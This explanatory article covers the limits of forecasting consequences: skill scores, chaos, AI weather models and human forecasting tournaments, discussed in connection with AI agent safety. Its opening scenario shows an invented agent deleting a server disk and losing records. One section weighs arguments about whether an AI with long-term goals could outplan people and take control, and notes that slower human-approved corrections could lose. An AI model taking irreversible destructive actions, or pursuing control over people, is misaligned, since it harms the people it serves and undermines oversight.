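# How far ahead AI systems can forecast the consequences of their own actions

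## What it means to forecast the consequences of an action

To forecast the consequences of an action is to state, before anyone takes it, what will follow from it by some later time and how probable each outcome is. AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by taking actions, increasingly make such forecasts. How far ahead their forecasts stay accurate matters for AI safety because several proposals for keeping agents from doing harm rely on a person or a system foreseeing the harm.

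Suppose an agent manages the servers a company rents from a cloud provider. It finds one whose processor has run at under 5% of capacity for weeks, and switches it off to save money. Within a minute, any program that was exchanging data with the server starts to return errors, which the monitoring system shows. After a month, the invoices fail to go out, because the job that prepares them ran on that server, and only on the last day of each month. After a year, the accountants look for the program that compiles the tax return, but it was stored on the same server, and the agent has since deleted the disk.

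The company is invented, but such agents are on the market. *Hitzefrei for On-Call* (Reimling, 2026) describes the Azure SRE Agent, which Microsoft made generally available in March 2026. It investigates faults in online services, looks for their causes and, if the customer allows it, acts on them itself. Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent now natively supports AWS and Google Cloud* (November 2026) gives the example of an application that fails in Microsoft's cloud while its data are in an Amazon database. A shutdown can cause damage across the same kind of boundary, in a system the agent can't observe. Amazon also has an agent for tuning customers' cloud systems, and *AWS seeks to automate cloud optimization with new AI agent* (Ghoshal, 2026) reports analysts' warning that its performance will depend on context.

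Human engineers have the same trouble. Microsoft's *Moving from a ‘Scream Test’ to holistic lifecycle management* recounts that before the company moved its own computing to the cloud, its staff had no good list of who owned which server. They switched off machines that looked inactive and waited for someone to complain. About 15% of all machines turned out to be unused. Others were needed only a few days a month or at busy times of the year, so a week without complaints after shutting one down was poor evidence that it was unused.

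### Four questions about one shutdown

Ordinary forecasting means predicting what will happen, such as whether a company's invoicing will fail next month. The natural starting point is the base rate, which is how often outcomes of this kind happen. It serves as the forecast when nothing more specific is known.

To forecast what an action will change, the forecaster has to compare what would happen if the agent took it with what would happen if it didn't. The difference between the two outcomes is the intervention effect. Suppose invoicing fails in 2% of months with the server on and would fail in 30% with it off. The intervention effect of turning the server off is then 28 percentage points. An agent could be very good at predicting failures and still be poor at estimating this effect, since nobody can observe the outcome that didn't happen.

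The tax program was lost because the agent later deleted the disk, so any forecast of the next tax season had to include a forecast of the agent's own choices. Those choices are hard to predict even for the agent, because they depend on things it has yet to observe and because its owner may rewrite its instructions or replace its model before the year is out.

An agent can sometimes get the result it wants by correcting course instead of forecasting. A thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees without forecasting the weather. An agent that switches off a server but keeps its disk, watches for errors and restarts the server at the first complaint can keep a company's services running without knowing in advance which of them would have failed. Microsoft's engineers worked like this. Correcting course can replace foresight as long as the error shows up early and the step can still be undone, so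 it works for switching off a server but not for wiping its disk.

Evidence of one of these abilities is weak evidence of the others. A program that forecasts elections well may have no information about the dependencies of server 14. An agent that finishes a day-long programming task has shown that it can adjust to events as they happen, but it may have predicted very few of them.

### Language models, agents and world models

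An agent, in the broad sense, is any system that observes an environment and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, so a thermostat counts as one. Most current agents are built around a language model, a program that predicts how a text continues, one word or piece of a word at a time. Developers train the model on enormous amounts of text, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. By itself, the model only produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program carries out its output as actions, feeds the results back in as new text, and repeats the cycle until the task is done.

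A world model predicts what an environment will do next, given its history and a proposed action. In symbols, it estimates P(next state | history, action). It may be a separate neural network, a hand-written simulator, or the language model itself, for example when it is prompted to predict what a monitoring screen will show after a server is turned off. To look several steps ahead, the agent feeds each predicted state back in as the input to the next prediction. This is called a rollout, and it requires a guess at what the agent will do at each step. Many agents have no explicit world model and choose actions directly from what they observe.

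Some safety designs subtract a penalty from an agent's reward according to how much its action changes the world, and others block an action if its predicted results look harmful. Both evaluate the action before any harm occurs, so they rely on a forecast. If that forecast doesn't connect shutting down an idle server with next year's tax return, neither the penalty nor the check will account for the shutdown's effect on the return.

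### Scoring forecasts

Suppose the agent gives a 20% chance that a shutdown will cause a fault, and it does cause one. That case alone doesn't show whether the forecast was bad. With many forecasts, one can check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About a fifth of the shutdowns to which the agent gave a 20% chance should cause faults. Meteorologists call calibration "reliability", as does the web guide *Forecast verification*. But a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated by giving the base rate every time, and those forecasts don't help identify which server is dangerous to shut down.

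The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes:

$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The squaring has a purpose. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term vanishes only when p equals q, so the best policy is to state one's honest probability. The second term is out of the forecaster's hands. It is largest for events that are a coin toss and shrinks as events become rare, so anyone can get a good Brier score on rare events by giving them low probabilities.

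For that reason forecasters also report a skill score, which compares a forecaster's error with a baseline's:

$$SS = 1 - \frac{BS_{forecaster}}{BS_{baseline}}$$

A perfect forecaster gets 1. Zero means no better than the baseline, and a negative score means worse.

The difference between accuracy and skill caused a dispute as early as 1884. Sergeant John Finley had issued 2,803 forecasts of whether tornadoes would form in regions east of the Rocky Mountains, and he reported that 96.6% were correct. A critic named Gilbert replied that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been correct in 98.2% of cases, as recounted in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill* (Stephenson, 2000). But that rule would have missed all 51 tornadoes, whereas Finley's forecasts showed some skill. He forecast a tornado on 55% of the occasions when one occurred and on under 3% of those when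 none did. If harm from an agent's actions is similarly rare, an agent that forecast every action to be harmless would also be highly accurate, even though it would miss every harmful one.

### Reading off a skill horizon

A horizon is the time, or the number of steps, between a forecast and the outcome it predicts. Suppose the server agent switches off ten machines. For each machine, it states the probability that a fault caused by the shutdown will be open one minute, one month and one year later. The company knows from earlier shutdowns that such a fault is open in 50% of cases after a minute, 20% after a month and 10% after a year, because people find and repair most of them. These rates are the baseline. The figures are invented.

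| Horizon | Agent's forecasts and what happened | Agent's Brier score | Base rate's Brier score | Skill score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 minute | 80% for five servers (four faults); 20% for five (one fault) | 0.160 | 0.250 | 0.36 |
| 1 month | 50% for two servers (one fault); 10% for eight (one fault) | 0.138 | 0.160 | 0.14 |
| 1 year | 30% for two servers (no fault); 10% for eight (one fault) | 0.106 | 0.090 | −0.18 |

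The agent's Brier score improves down the table, but its skill falls. The score improves only because faults are rarer at the longer horizons, which lowers the q(1 − q) part of the score from 0.25 to 0.09. Skill falls because that part shrinks faster than the agent's total error. The agent can tell the risky servers from the safe ones a minute ahead, but a year ahead it wrongly singles out two servers as risky and would have scored better by forecasting the base rate for all ten.

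The skill horizon is how far ahead a forecaster can predict better than a simple baseline, such as the base rate. Here it is somewhere between a month and a year.

Ten forecasts are far too few to establish that. If the one fault at a year had struck one of the two servers rated at 30%, the skill score would have been +0.27. *Forecast verification* warns that skill scores are unstable in small samples and that rarer events require more cases. Pooling the forecasts can also mislead. If one scores all thirty against a single base rate of 8 in 30, the agent's skill is a respectable 0.31, but much of that comes from knowing that faults are more common early on, and the pooled score no longer shows the failure at a year.

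Weather forecasters have a sound way to measure how far ahead they can forecast. In *The Forecast Skill Horizon*, Buizza and Leutbecher (2015) used a year of forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, with 107 starting dates. Each forecast combined 51 runs of the weather model from slightly different starting conditions, and the spread of the runs gave the probabilities. The baseline was "climatology", the distribution of past weather for that time of year, taken from twenty years of records. They scored both with a measure related to the Brier score that handles quantities such as temperature, and set the skill horizon at the point where the forecast's advantage over the baseline stopped being statistically significant at the 99% level.

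Other fields define the skill horizon slightly differently and use conflicting terms for it. Wesselkamp, Albrecht and colleagues (2024), in *The ecological forecast limit revisited*, call it the "forecast limit" and place it at the first time the forecast is no better than the reference. *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (2026), a study of air pollution, uses the largest lead time with a skill score above zero. If skill is positive on day 1, negative on day 2 and positive again on day 3, the horizon is day 2 by the ecologists' definition and day 3 by the pollution study's. The pollution study also uses a different baseline, persistence, which assumes that the latest measured value will continue. Persistence is usually hard to beat over a minute and easy to beat over a year, so a skill horizon means little unless the reader knows the baseline.

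Past the skill horizon, a forecaster can do much worse than the baseline, as the server agent did. According to *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026), the American ensemble forecast GEFS typically loses its advantage over climatology after one to two weeks for surface conditions, and its skill for some variables is often negative at one week. A forecaster aware of its limits would return to predicting the base rate, which would keep its skill at zero.

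The usefulness of a forecast depends on the decision as well as on the forecast's skill. Suppose leaving a server on for a year costs $600 and losing the tax program would cost $60,000. Switching the server off then makes sense only if the chance of the loss is below 1%. If the base rate is 10%, a forecast with zero skill is enough to decide to leave the server on. But an agent that beats the base rate and still cannot tell a 0.5% risk from a 3% risk is no help with this decision. Estimating a base rate also requires a record of similar actions, which may not exist for a new kind of action.

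### Why no single number of days can be the answer

Even for one forecasting system in one year, the skill horizon varies widely with what is being predicted. *Living with the butterfly effect* (Buizza, Leutbecher and Thorpe, 2015) reports that European forecasts of near-instantaneous air temperature about 1.5 kilometres up, at a resolution of 170 kilometres, kept some skill for 23 days in the northern hemisphere and 16.5 in the southern. Averaging over eight days raised the southern figure to 25 days and the northern one past 28, the longest range the study could check. Very detailed forecasts, such as those of surface conditions at a particular place and moment, had skill for less than 10 days, while forecasts of monthly average sea temperatures in the tropical Pacific had skill for up to a year. According to the paper, skill close to the horizon is very small, and few users can make use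 of it.

The figures also go out of date. In 2013, the same system could forecast the Madden-Julian oscillation, a slow pattern of tropical rain and wind, 27 days ahead, and that range had grown by about a day per year since 2004.

How far ahead an agent can forecast the consequences of its actions probably depends on how detailed the question is. An agent can probably predict whether switching off a hundred idle servers will lower next year's bill, but it may have no skill at predicting, even a week ahead, which program will fail on the third of March because server 14 is gone.

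## Limits on prediction that greater intelligence does not remove

Forecasters can usually predict further ahead with more data or a better model, but in a chaotic system the same effort extends the forecast less and less. Small differences in the starting state of such a system grow exponentially, so two states that no instrument can tell apart today lead to plainly different outcomes later. The weather is the standard example. Even a forecaster with a perfect model of the atmosphere and unlimited computing power would eventually fail, because no one can measure the starting state exactly.

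### How much time precision buys

Suppose a forecaster measures the starting state with an error δ, and the error grows at a rate λ. After a time t, the error is

$$\delta(t) = \delta\, e^{\lambda t}$$

The forecast is useful until this reaches Δ, the largest error the user can tolerate. Setting δ(t) equal to Δ and solving for t gives the prediction time:

$$t = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

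The growth rate λ is a property of the system, so better forecasting does not change it. A more capable forecaster can reduce the initial error δ, but because the forecast length depends on the logarithm of δ, each tenfold reduction extends the forecast by the same amount of time. If an initial error of a hundredth of Δ allows a one-week forecast, a two-week forecast needs an initial error of a ten-thousandth of Δ. The formula is only approximate, since λ is an average over many starting states and errors grow more slowly once they are large. It also assumes a perfect model, so real forecasters do worse.

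Heninger (2023) analysed a simplified pinball table in which a ball moves without friction between three round disks. Each disk has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the gaps L between them are 5 centimetres wide. If the ball arrives a tiny distance ε off its intended path, it hits the disk where the surface is angled differently by at least ε/R. Reflection doubles that angle, so when the ball reaches the next disk, it is at least (2L/R)ε off course, which is 5ε with these measurements. Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by about five, and λ is ln 5, or 1.61 per bounce.

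An initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, grows fivefold with each bounce. After twelve bounces it has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball predicted to hit the centre of a disk may miss it.

| Error in the starting position | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
| --- | --- |
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
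| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| 1 nanometre | 10.4 |
| 1 picometre (a hundredth of an atom's width) | 14.7 |

Each row is a thousand times more precise than the one above it and gains about four bounces.

Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict more than 12 of a ball's bounces off disks, because quantum mechanics rules out placing the ball more precisely than an atom's width. The exact number is doubtful because the quantum limit depends on the ball's mass. For an 80-gram steel ball, that limit alone would allow about 20 bounces, though the jostling of atoms in the ball and the disks probably interferes sooner. But the exact number matters little, because ten million times more precision than Heninger allows would add only ten bounces.

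In one respect, the atmosphere is harder to predict than the pinball table, where small and large errors grow at the same rate. Errors in small atmospheric features, such as single clouds, grow much faster than errors in large ones, such as storm systems, and then spread to the larger scales. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues explain in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) that this "real" butterfly effect puts an upper limit on how far ahead anyone can forecast. Each gain in precision adds less time than the last. If the first tenfold gain adds four days, the next two days, the next one day, and so on, the total can never exceed eight days, however good the instruments become.

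Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the familiar limit of about two weeks on weather forecasts to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues. Errors in that report's early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. Later estimates from more realistic models are slightly longer, at 15 to 17 days in the middle latitudes and over 20 in the tropics.

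### What AI has gained in weather forecasting

AI weather models use decades of past weather to learn how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, whereas traditional models solve the equations of physics. Meteorologists check both against the actual weather every day, so weather forecasting gives the best measurements of how much further ahead AI can predict a chaotic system.

The clearest recent gain is in hurricane forecasting. According to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), which accompanied a paper in *Nature*, its WeatherNext model predicts a storm's path, strength and wind field three days ahead about as well as earlier models did two days ahead. At the pace of the past twenty years, forecasters would have needed about a decade to gain that extra day. The model was trained on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and the records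 of nearly 5,000 storms. It computes a 15-day forecast in under a minute, so in 2026 DeepMind could run 1,000 versions of each storm's future, up from 50 the year before. More runs give better estimates of the probability of rare outcomes, such as a storm suddenly becoming far stronger, but they don't remove the uncertainty.

Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that by early September the model's live forecasts of storm paths in both the Atlantic and the Pacific had been more accurate that year than those of every other publicly available model and the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts.

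Sudden strengthening of tropical cyclones is still difficult to forecast. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts describes a group of storms for which its own AI model's wind speed forecasts were off by around 70 knots. A simple AI correction cut the error to about 23 knots, but *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* reports that all systems still underestimate the peak of some of these storms, and that the moment of fastest strengthening is hard to predict.

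Starting from a smaller error is one way to forecast further ahead. *WeatherNext 3*, DeepMind's newer model, can begin a forecast every hour from the latest satellite data. But the hurricane model gained its extra day using data on a fairly coarse grid of 28 by 28 kilometres, and Google DeepMind calls the reason for the gain an open question.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues propose that AI weather models avoid the fast-growing errors in the smallest features of the air because they don't have to represent those features. The models learn from snapshots that are usually 6 to 24 hours apart and leave out the smallest features, so they learn only how these affect large-scale weather on average. The researchers tested this on a set of equations that imitates the atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Models trained only on coarse records of the slow variables predicted those variables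 with about a seventh of the error of models trained on everything. Huawei's Pangu-Weather showed the same pattern. The version that advances 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that advances one hour at a time did so for only 2.0 days. Part of that gap may exist simply because the hourly version makes 24 predictions a day, each of which can add error.

A forecaster can sometimes predict further ahead by ignoring detail, but this can't help with questions about the detail itself, such as whether a particular street will flood.

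### Whether two weeks is really the limit

Researchers usually estimate how far ahead weather can be predicted by running a model twice from almost identical states and measuring how long the runs take to differ as much as the weather on two unrelated days. AI models are poorly suited to this test because, if a model hasn't learned how fast small errors grow, its runs will stay similar for longer than two real atmospheres would.

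Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained networks to predict the weather backwards in time. Friction and mixing erase detail from the atmosphere, so recovering an earlier state from a later one should be practically impossible. Their network's backward predictions were still useful out to 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for its forward counterpart, so it had evidently learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere.

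Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, examined four newer models that produce many possible futures instead of one. In all four, errors spread from small scales to large ones, as they should, but the models reproduced the rapid early growth of the smallest errors poorly. The evidence for this weakness is thin, because all the forecasts began on a single date in June 2021, and in three of the models the errors at a scale of 400 kilometres were already about as large as they could get at the start. Only NeuralGCM started with small errors at that scale, which should have grown quickly but didn't.

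Vonich and Hakim avoided this difficulty by comparing an AI model with the actual weather instead of with itself. They ran GraphCast, an earlier DeepMind model, from 732 starting times in 2020. For each one, they adjusted the starting state until the forecast matched the weather that followed as closely as possible. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in measuring the atmosphere, and they reduced the forecast error at ten days by 86% on average. For 61 of the starting times, they fitted the starting state to 32 days of weather. Those forecasts had statistically detectable skill for 33 days. They stayed above the usual threshold for a useful forecast, a correlation of 0.6 between predicted and actual departures from normal weather, for 27.5 days.

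No one could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method uses the following month's weather to choose the starting state. The adjustments to the starting state also partly compensate for GraphCast's errors. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, its error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast.

The prediction-time formula also implies that long forecasts need an extremely precise starting state. The difference between two nearly identical GraphCast runs doubles about every day, so an error grows about a billionfold in thirty days. The researchers had to switch to more precise computer arithmetic to go past 14 days. No network of weather stations and satellites comes close to the precision needed for a thirty-day forecast.

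Vonich and Hakim's result is still evidence about the atmosphere. They could adjust only about 1.6% as many numbers as the weather sequence they had to match contained, which left little room for storing the answer in the adjustments. The average adjustment also made physical sense, because it strengthened tropical air circulation, which other research suggests the starting data underestimate. Vonich and Hakim suspect that errors in small features affect large-scale weather less than the standard theory holds. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) interprets the result as skill in predicting slowly changing patterns that span much of the planet, and notes that so far it has come from GraphCast alone. The two-week limit now looks less certain for such patterns. The experiments give no reason to revise it for the weather in one town on one day, because they used a version of GraphCast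 that divides the world into squares about 100 kilometres across.

### What stays predictable

Past the limit, a forecaster can still predict how often things happen. Over many pinballs, each of three identical disks will take about a third of the hits, even though no one can tell which disk a particular ball will strike on its twentieth bounce. Oslo will almost certainly be colder on a given day next January than in July, even though no one can forecast that day's temperature. Forecasts of averages and slowly changing variables also stay accurate further ahead than forecasts of single moments, as the European weather forecasts showed.

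Forecasting how often events occur requires little or no information about the present state. *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (2026) reports an extreme case in which two AI weather models, Aurora and SFNO, produced realistic weather after starting from random noise instead of measured weather. Different noise led to different weather sequences, and neither model replayed its training data over a year-long run. A detailed, realistic prediction is therefore not evidence that the predictor has any skill that far ahead.

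Even the frequencies of different outcomes can be unpredictable. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) describes two ways this can happen. In some chaotic systems, the pattern of behaviour changes unpredictably over time, so past frequencies are a poor guide to future ones. In others, the long-run pattern depends on how the system started. Some regularities may survive even then, such as how a fluid's energy divides between large and small swirls. Heninger and Johnson think a superintelligence, meaning a system far more intelligent than any person, might find regularities that people have missed, but it could not recover the detail that chaos has destroyed.

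A farmer deciding which crop to plant needs to know only the usual range of summer weather, but deciding in April which day to harvest would require a forecast that no one can make.

### Does superior intelligence matter less at long horizons?

In 2022, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman applied this idea to companies and governments in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They were responding to the fear that AI systems with long-term goals of their own will outplan humanity and take control. They expect AI to surpass people in many technical fields, but they argue that an AI system with long-term goals would face people who have AI tools for short tasks, such as writing software or checking it for security flaws. To win, the system would need a large advantage in long-range strategy, and they doubt that intelligence gives one.

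Barak and Edelman start from the skill horizon. A sophisticated forecaster beats a simple rule of thumb by a wide margin at short range, but the margin disappears at long range. By this reasoning, an AI engineer could far outperform a human engineer, while an AI chief executive would have a much smaller advantage, if any, over a human one with AI advisers. They claim that economies resemble chaotic systems in their sensitivity to small differences, not that economies meet the formal definition of chaos.

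Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information were the key to leading a company or a country, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean. They cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests, where members of parliament averaged 0.7 standard deviations above the mean and mayors 0.6. Doctors averaged 1.2, economists 1.0, and lawyers and judges 0.9. The heads of companies with at least 250 employees averaged 0.85, yet earned three times as much as doctors.

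The numbers give this argument little support. Lawyers and heads of large companies differ by only 0.05 standard deviations. Among chief executives, the average rises from 0.4 in firms with 10 to 24 employees to 0.6 in medium-sized firms and 0.85 in the largest. If running a bigger firm takes longer-range decisions, that trend counts against the argument. AI Impacts, the research group that published Heninger's pinball analysis, offers a simpler explanation in *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023). If chief executives also need other qualities, such as charisma, and few people have them all, firms will often pass over the most intelligent candidates. An AI system need not face the same trade-off.

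AI Impacts also corrects Barak and Edelman's reasoning. Good rules of thumb for an unpredictable system are hard to find, so the skill needed for the best possible result may not fall at long horizons, but each further increase in intelligence brings less benefit. On this view, Barak and Edelman have shown that the gap between people and a superintelligence may be smaller than one would expect, but not that it is close to zero. In pinball, for example, a player who can locate the ball to the nearest millimetre can foresee about two bounces, and one with atomic precision can foresee about twelve. The returns to precision diminish steeply, but the second player still sees six times as far.

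Chaos theory may also be the wrong theory for much of what a long-term planner cares about. Its standard results describe systems that stay within a bounded range of states and gradually lose all trace of where they started. Wealth and technology have instead grown for centuries, and an agent that doubles its resources this year will probably still be ahead in ten years. A defender of Barak and Edelman can answer that a simple trend line captures this growth, and that the rest is noise no one can predict. That answer is enough if the goal is only to forecast the trend. But a planner can also look for the investment or invention that will grow fastest, and superior intelligence might help a great deal with that, though neither side has measured how much.

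### Steering what one cannot predict

The strongest reply to arguments from chaos is that an agent can often correct course, as a thermostat does, instead of forecasting far ahead. Heninger describes how expert pinball players catch the ball with a flipper, shoot it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them, and avoid the disks as far as possible. They do this instead of computing twelve bounces. Heninger takes this as evidence that chaos limits a player's abilities, but it shows equally well that limited prediction need not limit the score.

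An agent can also control the chaotic part directly if it can act often enough. Suppose a camera locates the ball to within a millimetre after every bounce, and a magnet nudges it back onto its intended path. The remaining error of 1 millimetre grows to about 5 millimetres by the next disk, before the magnet corrects it again. With these corrections, the ball could follow its path for a million bounces. Without them, even a hundred bounces would require a starting error of about 10⁻⁷² metres, far smaller than an atomic nucleus. Engineers use the same principle to confine the hot, turbulent gas in experimental fusion reactors.

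Steering still requires prediction, but only as far ahead as the next correction. If the magnet acts only on every fourth bounce, the 1-millimetre error grows to 625 millimetres between corrections, and the magnet can no longer steer the ball. Successful steering therefore depends on how quickly the agent can observe and respond compared with how fast errors grow.

The economists Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen studied an easier version of this problem in *Prediction: The Long and the Short of It* (2021). In their model, a decision-maker keeps adjusting an activity to a changing environment and pays a cost for every adjustment. Short-range forecasts can partly replace long-range ones because the decision-maker can change course as new forecasts arrive. Millner and Heyen found that short-range accuracy can matter much more than long-range accuracy, even when adjustments are expensive and the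 decision-maker cares a lot about the distant future.

This weakens Barak and Edelman's argument, since an AI system could pursue a distant goal through many short forecasts and quick corrections. It doesn't defeat the argument, because people with AI tools could do the same. The outcome might then depend on which side can make corrections faster. If a person has to approve each of the tools' corrections and the opposing system acts on its own, the people would make corrections less often, like the magnet that acts on every fourth bounce.

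Steering is much less help to an agent that is supposed to avoid harm, because an agent can correct only the quantities it measures. As AI Impacts points out, people can partly control the weather, for example by seeding clouds, if they adjust their actions every day as errors grow. An agent that seeds clouds to keep a reservoir full can watch the water level and adjust the seeding. But the seeding may also cause a flood in another country three weeks later. The agent can't foresee that flood, and even afterwards no one can trace it to the seeding, because no one can observe the weather that would have occurred without it. Choosing a different action would not avoid the problem, since almost any action eventually changes the details of the weather. This is also a difficulty for penalties on an agent's impact.

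## How the accuracy of human forecasters falls with distance in time

The record of forecasts about elections, wars and inventions is much smaller than that of weather forecasts, and most of it covers horizons of less than a year. Many of these forecasts come from tournaments in which many people give probabilities for the same events and the organisers score them afterwards.

### One year ahead

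The best-known tournament data come from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that recruited thousands of volunteers between 2011 and 2015. They forecast world events for IARPA, an agency that funds research for US intelligence. The project called its most accurate participants superforecasters, and their scores have since become a benchmark for AI. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), by Luke Muehlhauser of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reproduces a chart of the volunteers' accuracy by how far ahead they forecast, covering three years of forecasts on yes-or-no questions.

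The chart uses AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a forecaster rated a randomly chosen event that happened as more likely than a randomly chosen event that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1. Just before a question closed, superforecasters and ordinary participants both scored close to 1. About 375 days before, ordinary participants scored near 0.5, while superforecasters were still well above it. Superforecasters did about as well at 375 days as at 125.

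Muehlhauser notes that these results are at least compatible with superforecasters' accuracy falling "fairly slowly" beyond a year. The chart supports this only weakly. Most of the project's forecasts were for one to six months ahead, and only questions open for more than a year could have forecasts from 375 days before they closed, so the two ends of the chart cover different sets of questions. AUC also doesn't measure calibration, so a forecaster who gave 3% to every event that happened and 2% to every event that didn't would get a perfect score of 1.

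Accuracy can also rise towards the closing date without forecasters becoming more skilled. Suppose the question is whether a minister will resign this year, and the chance is 5% in each month. On 1 January, the best forecast is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, with an expected Brier score of 0.25. By 1 December, either the minister has already resigned and the answer is certain, or one month remains and the forecast is 5%, so the expected score falls to 0.03. The forecaster used the same monthly rate on both dates, and the score improved only because time had passed.

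### Why distant events can look easier to forecast

Two websites for amateur forecasters, Metaculus and PredictionBook, have data over longer horizons. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the pseudonymous blogger niplav analysed about 44,000 individual forecasts from PredictionBook and about 48,000 from Metaculus, each of which is a running median of users' forecasts. The longest forecasts ran nearly four years on Metaculus and just over ten on PredictionBook, but half the forecasts on each site were made within about four months of the outcome.

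On both sites, early forecasts were generally less accurate than later forecasts on the same question. In prediction markets, people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs, and the price serves as a probability. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that these prices also generally became more accurate as the outcome approached and news came in.

When niplav compared whole questions with each other, the pattern reversed. PredictionBook questions with a longer span had slightly better scores, with a correlation of −0.05 between span and Brier score. The figure for Metaculus, −0.01, is indistinguishable from zero. Charles Dillon found something similar in 2021, in an analysis of PredictionBook for the research group Rethink Priorities:

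| Horizon | Number of forecasts | Average Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 |
| 1 to 3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 |
| 3 to 5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 |

On Metaculus, scores were a little worse for horizons over a year (0.167 to 0.169) than for those under a year (0.151). Dillon found that the mix of experienced and inexperienced users on PredictionBook was about the same at every horizon. If experienced forecasters had answered more of the long-range questions, that could have affected the comparison between horizons, since people with over 100 forecasts averaged 0.153 and people with only one averaged 0.245, barely better than always answering 50%.

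The likely explanation is that people ask different kinds of questions about the near and the distant future. Four invented forecasts are enough to produce the effect:

| Question | Outcome | Early forecast | Brier score | Later forecast | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Will the challenger win next month's election? | Yes | 50%, 30 days ahead | 0.25 | 70%, 1 day ahead | 0.09 |
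| Will the country's border change within three years? | No | 20%, 3 years ahead | 0.04 | 10%, 1 year ahead | 0.01 |

Forecasts on both questions improve as the outcome approaches. But the two forecasts made a year or more ahead have an average score of 0.025, and the two from the last month average 0.17, where lower is better. Pooling all four would wrongly suggest that people forecast better years ahead than weeks ahead, an example of Simpson's paradox. The early forecasts score better because they are about borders, which seldom move, while the late ones are about a close election, which is hard to call even the day before.

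The choice of questions also makes it very hard to estimate a skill horizon from the pooled data. niplav fitted two types of curve to the forecasts and looked for the point where the Brier score reaches 0.24, almost as bad as always answering 50%. For Metaculus, that point was 3.6 years on one curve and 75 days on the other. For PredictionBook, it was 18 years and less than a day. Fitting the first type of curve to each question separately gave an average of more than 10²⁰ years. The blogger rightly advises readers not to believe these numbers too much.

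Dillon found that events happened less often than forecasters expected, especially at long horizons. Under a rough correction that Dillon fitted to the PredictionBook data, a 50% forecast becomes about 45% if it was made less than a year ahead, and about 32% if it was made more than five years ahead. Most of the questions asked whether a particular thing would happen, and Dillon suspects that people are reluctant to give a low probability to a plausible story about the distant future, even when such things rarely happen.

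*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) reports a different bias on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest prediction markets. Long before the outcome, prices are too close to 50%, so likely events happen more often than the price implies and unlikely ones less often. Some of this bias may reflect traders' incentives more than their foresight. A winning bet pays the same whether it settles in a month or in five years, whereas money in the stock market can grow in the meantime. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) explains that traders with better uses for their money therefore stay out of long-range markets, which makes the prices less accurate. Both markets now pay interest on open bets to attract these traders.

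### Up to twenty-five years ahead

To separate the effect of distance from the effect of question choice, a researcher has to ask about the same events at several horizons and then wait for the outcomes. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, later a leader of the Good Judgment Project, did this in 1988 and 1997 as a small part of a study of expert judgement. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports how the forecasts turned out.

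In 1988, 13 people estimated the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and confirm it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people did the same for a revised list of 21 and also considered 40 cases in which a border might change or a region might break away. Some were specialists in the subject, and the others were highly educated generalists. They had about a minute per country.

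Tetlock and colleagues compared these forecasts with two simple rules. One always predicts no change, and the other always predicts the base rate for the years that followed. No forecaster could have known that rate in advance, so it is an unusually tough baseline. The table gives Brier scores.

| Subject and horizon | How often it happened | Base rate | No change | Generalists | Specialists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
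| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

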